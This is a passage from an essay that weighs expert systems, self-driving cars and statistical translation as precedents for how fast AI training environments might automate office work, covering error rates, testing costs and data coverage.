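Most office work also allows time to resolve doubts and fix mistakes. A self-driving car has seconds to act when it can't interpret an intersection, but an accounting agent can leave a doubtful invoice until morning. If it enters the wrong amount, someone can usually correct the books. An employer can therefore use a model that handles 90% of invoices and passes the rest to a person. A taxi company whose cars can drive themselves for 90% of a ride still needs someone in the car or on standby.

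Testing is also easier. By RAND's formula, an employer that will accept one serious error per 1,000 invoices needs a test run of about 3,000 invoices with no serious errors. A large company might process that many in a day, but it would have to check every one.

Some office errors, like car crashes, are rare but do serious harm. Suppose a model sends $5 million to a fraudster once in a million payments. The average loss is $5 per payment, which could exceed the savings on labor. Showing that the error rate is lower than that would take about three million payments without such a loss. Errors in medical orders and missed court deadlines can be similarly serious, which is another reason for human review to persist in such work.

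On the other hand, driving is a single occupation with published rules and a fairly clear measure of success. Broad job automation covers hundreds of occupations, many of which have neither. Office automation may therefore begin sooner than the driving precedent suggests, but take longer to cover most jobs.

### How broad data replaced hand-written language rules

Language processing is the best precedent for Mechanize's side. For decades, developers of translation software wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand for each pair of languages. Around 1990, researchers at IBM instead used the debates of Canada's Parliament, which were published in English and French. Their program used well over a million pairs of sentences to estimate which words and phrases corresponded, so the researchers didn't have to write rules for French grammar.

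The change was slow at first. Google Translate used hand-written rules from the company Systran for most languages until 2007, then its own statistical method, which it began replacing with neural networks in 2016. Developers then trained single models on many languages, so that data in one language could improve translation in another. GPT-3, the precedent that Mechanize's founders cite, extended this approach from translation to many language tasks.

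Expert labor was a temporary bottleneck because a broader source of data replaced it. Building environments could also be a temporary bottleneck if models learn to generate them well, or if developers can make them from ordinary company records. Software has come closest to this because it has public code and existing tests.

But Parliament's records were unusually convenient because each English sentence came with a professional French translation, so the data included both the problem and a good answer. A company's emails show what an accountant decided about a disputed invoice, but often don't show whether she was right, so developers would still need someone to judge the decision.

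Translation coverage also depended on how much data each language had. In 2024, Google Translate reached 243 of the roughly 7,000 languages in use. These include the languages that most people speak, so the service is very useful, but it still leaves out thousands of smaller languages. If office work follows this pattern, models will become good at common tasks with plenty of records long before they can handle a small firm's unusual tasks.

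### Three different forecasts

Each precedent leads to a different forecast for environments:

| Precedent | Speed | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Useful within a few years in a narrow field, with no later acceleration | Expert labor for every field, plus heavy upkeep that valuable fields can repay | One field at a time |
| Driving | More than a decade before the first public service, then months for each similar city | Very high at first, then lower for each similar setting | Ordinary conditions first, with people helping in unusual ones |
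| Language processing | Nearly two decades of gradual replacement, then rapid improvement | Low for each added task once broad data exists | Broad, but poor where data is scarce |

The number of expert hours needed to add another occupation would help show which forecast is right. If the tenth occupation takes as many hours as the first, environments resemble expert systems. If occupations similar to earlier ones take fewer hours but unfamiliar ones don't, self-driving cars are the better precedent. If even unfamiliar occupations come to take few hours, language processing is the right precedent. The total hours that suppliers advertise aren't enough to tell which of these is happening, because they rise both when each occupation needs more work and when laboratories buy training for more occupations.
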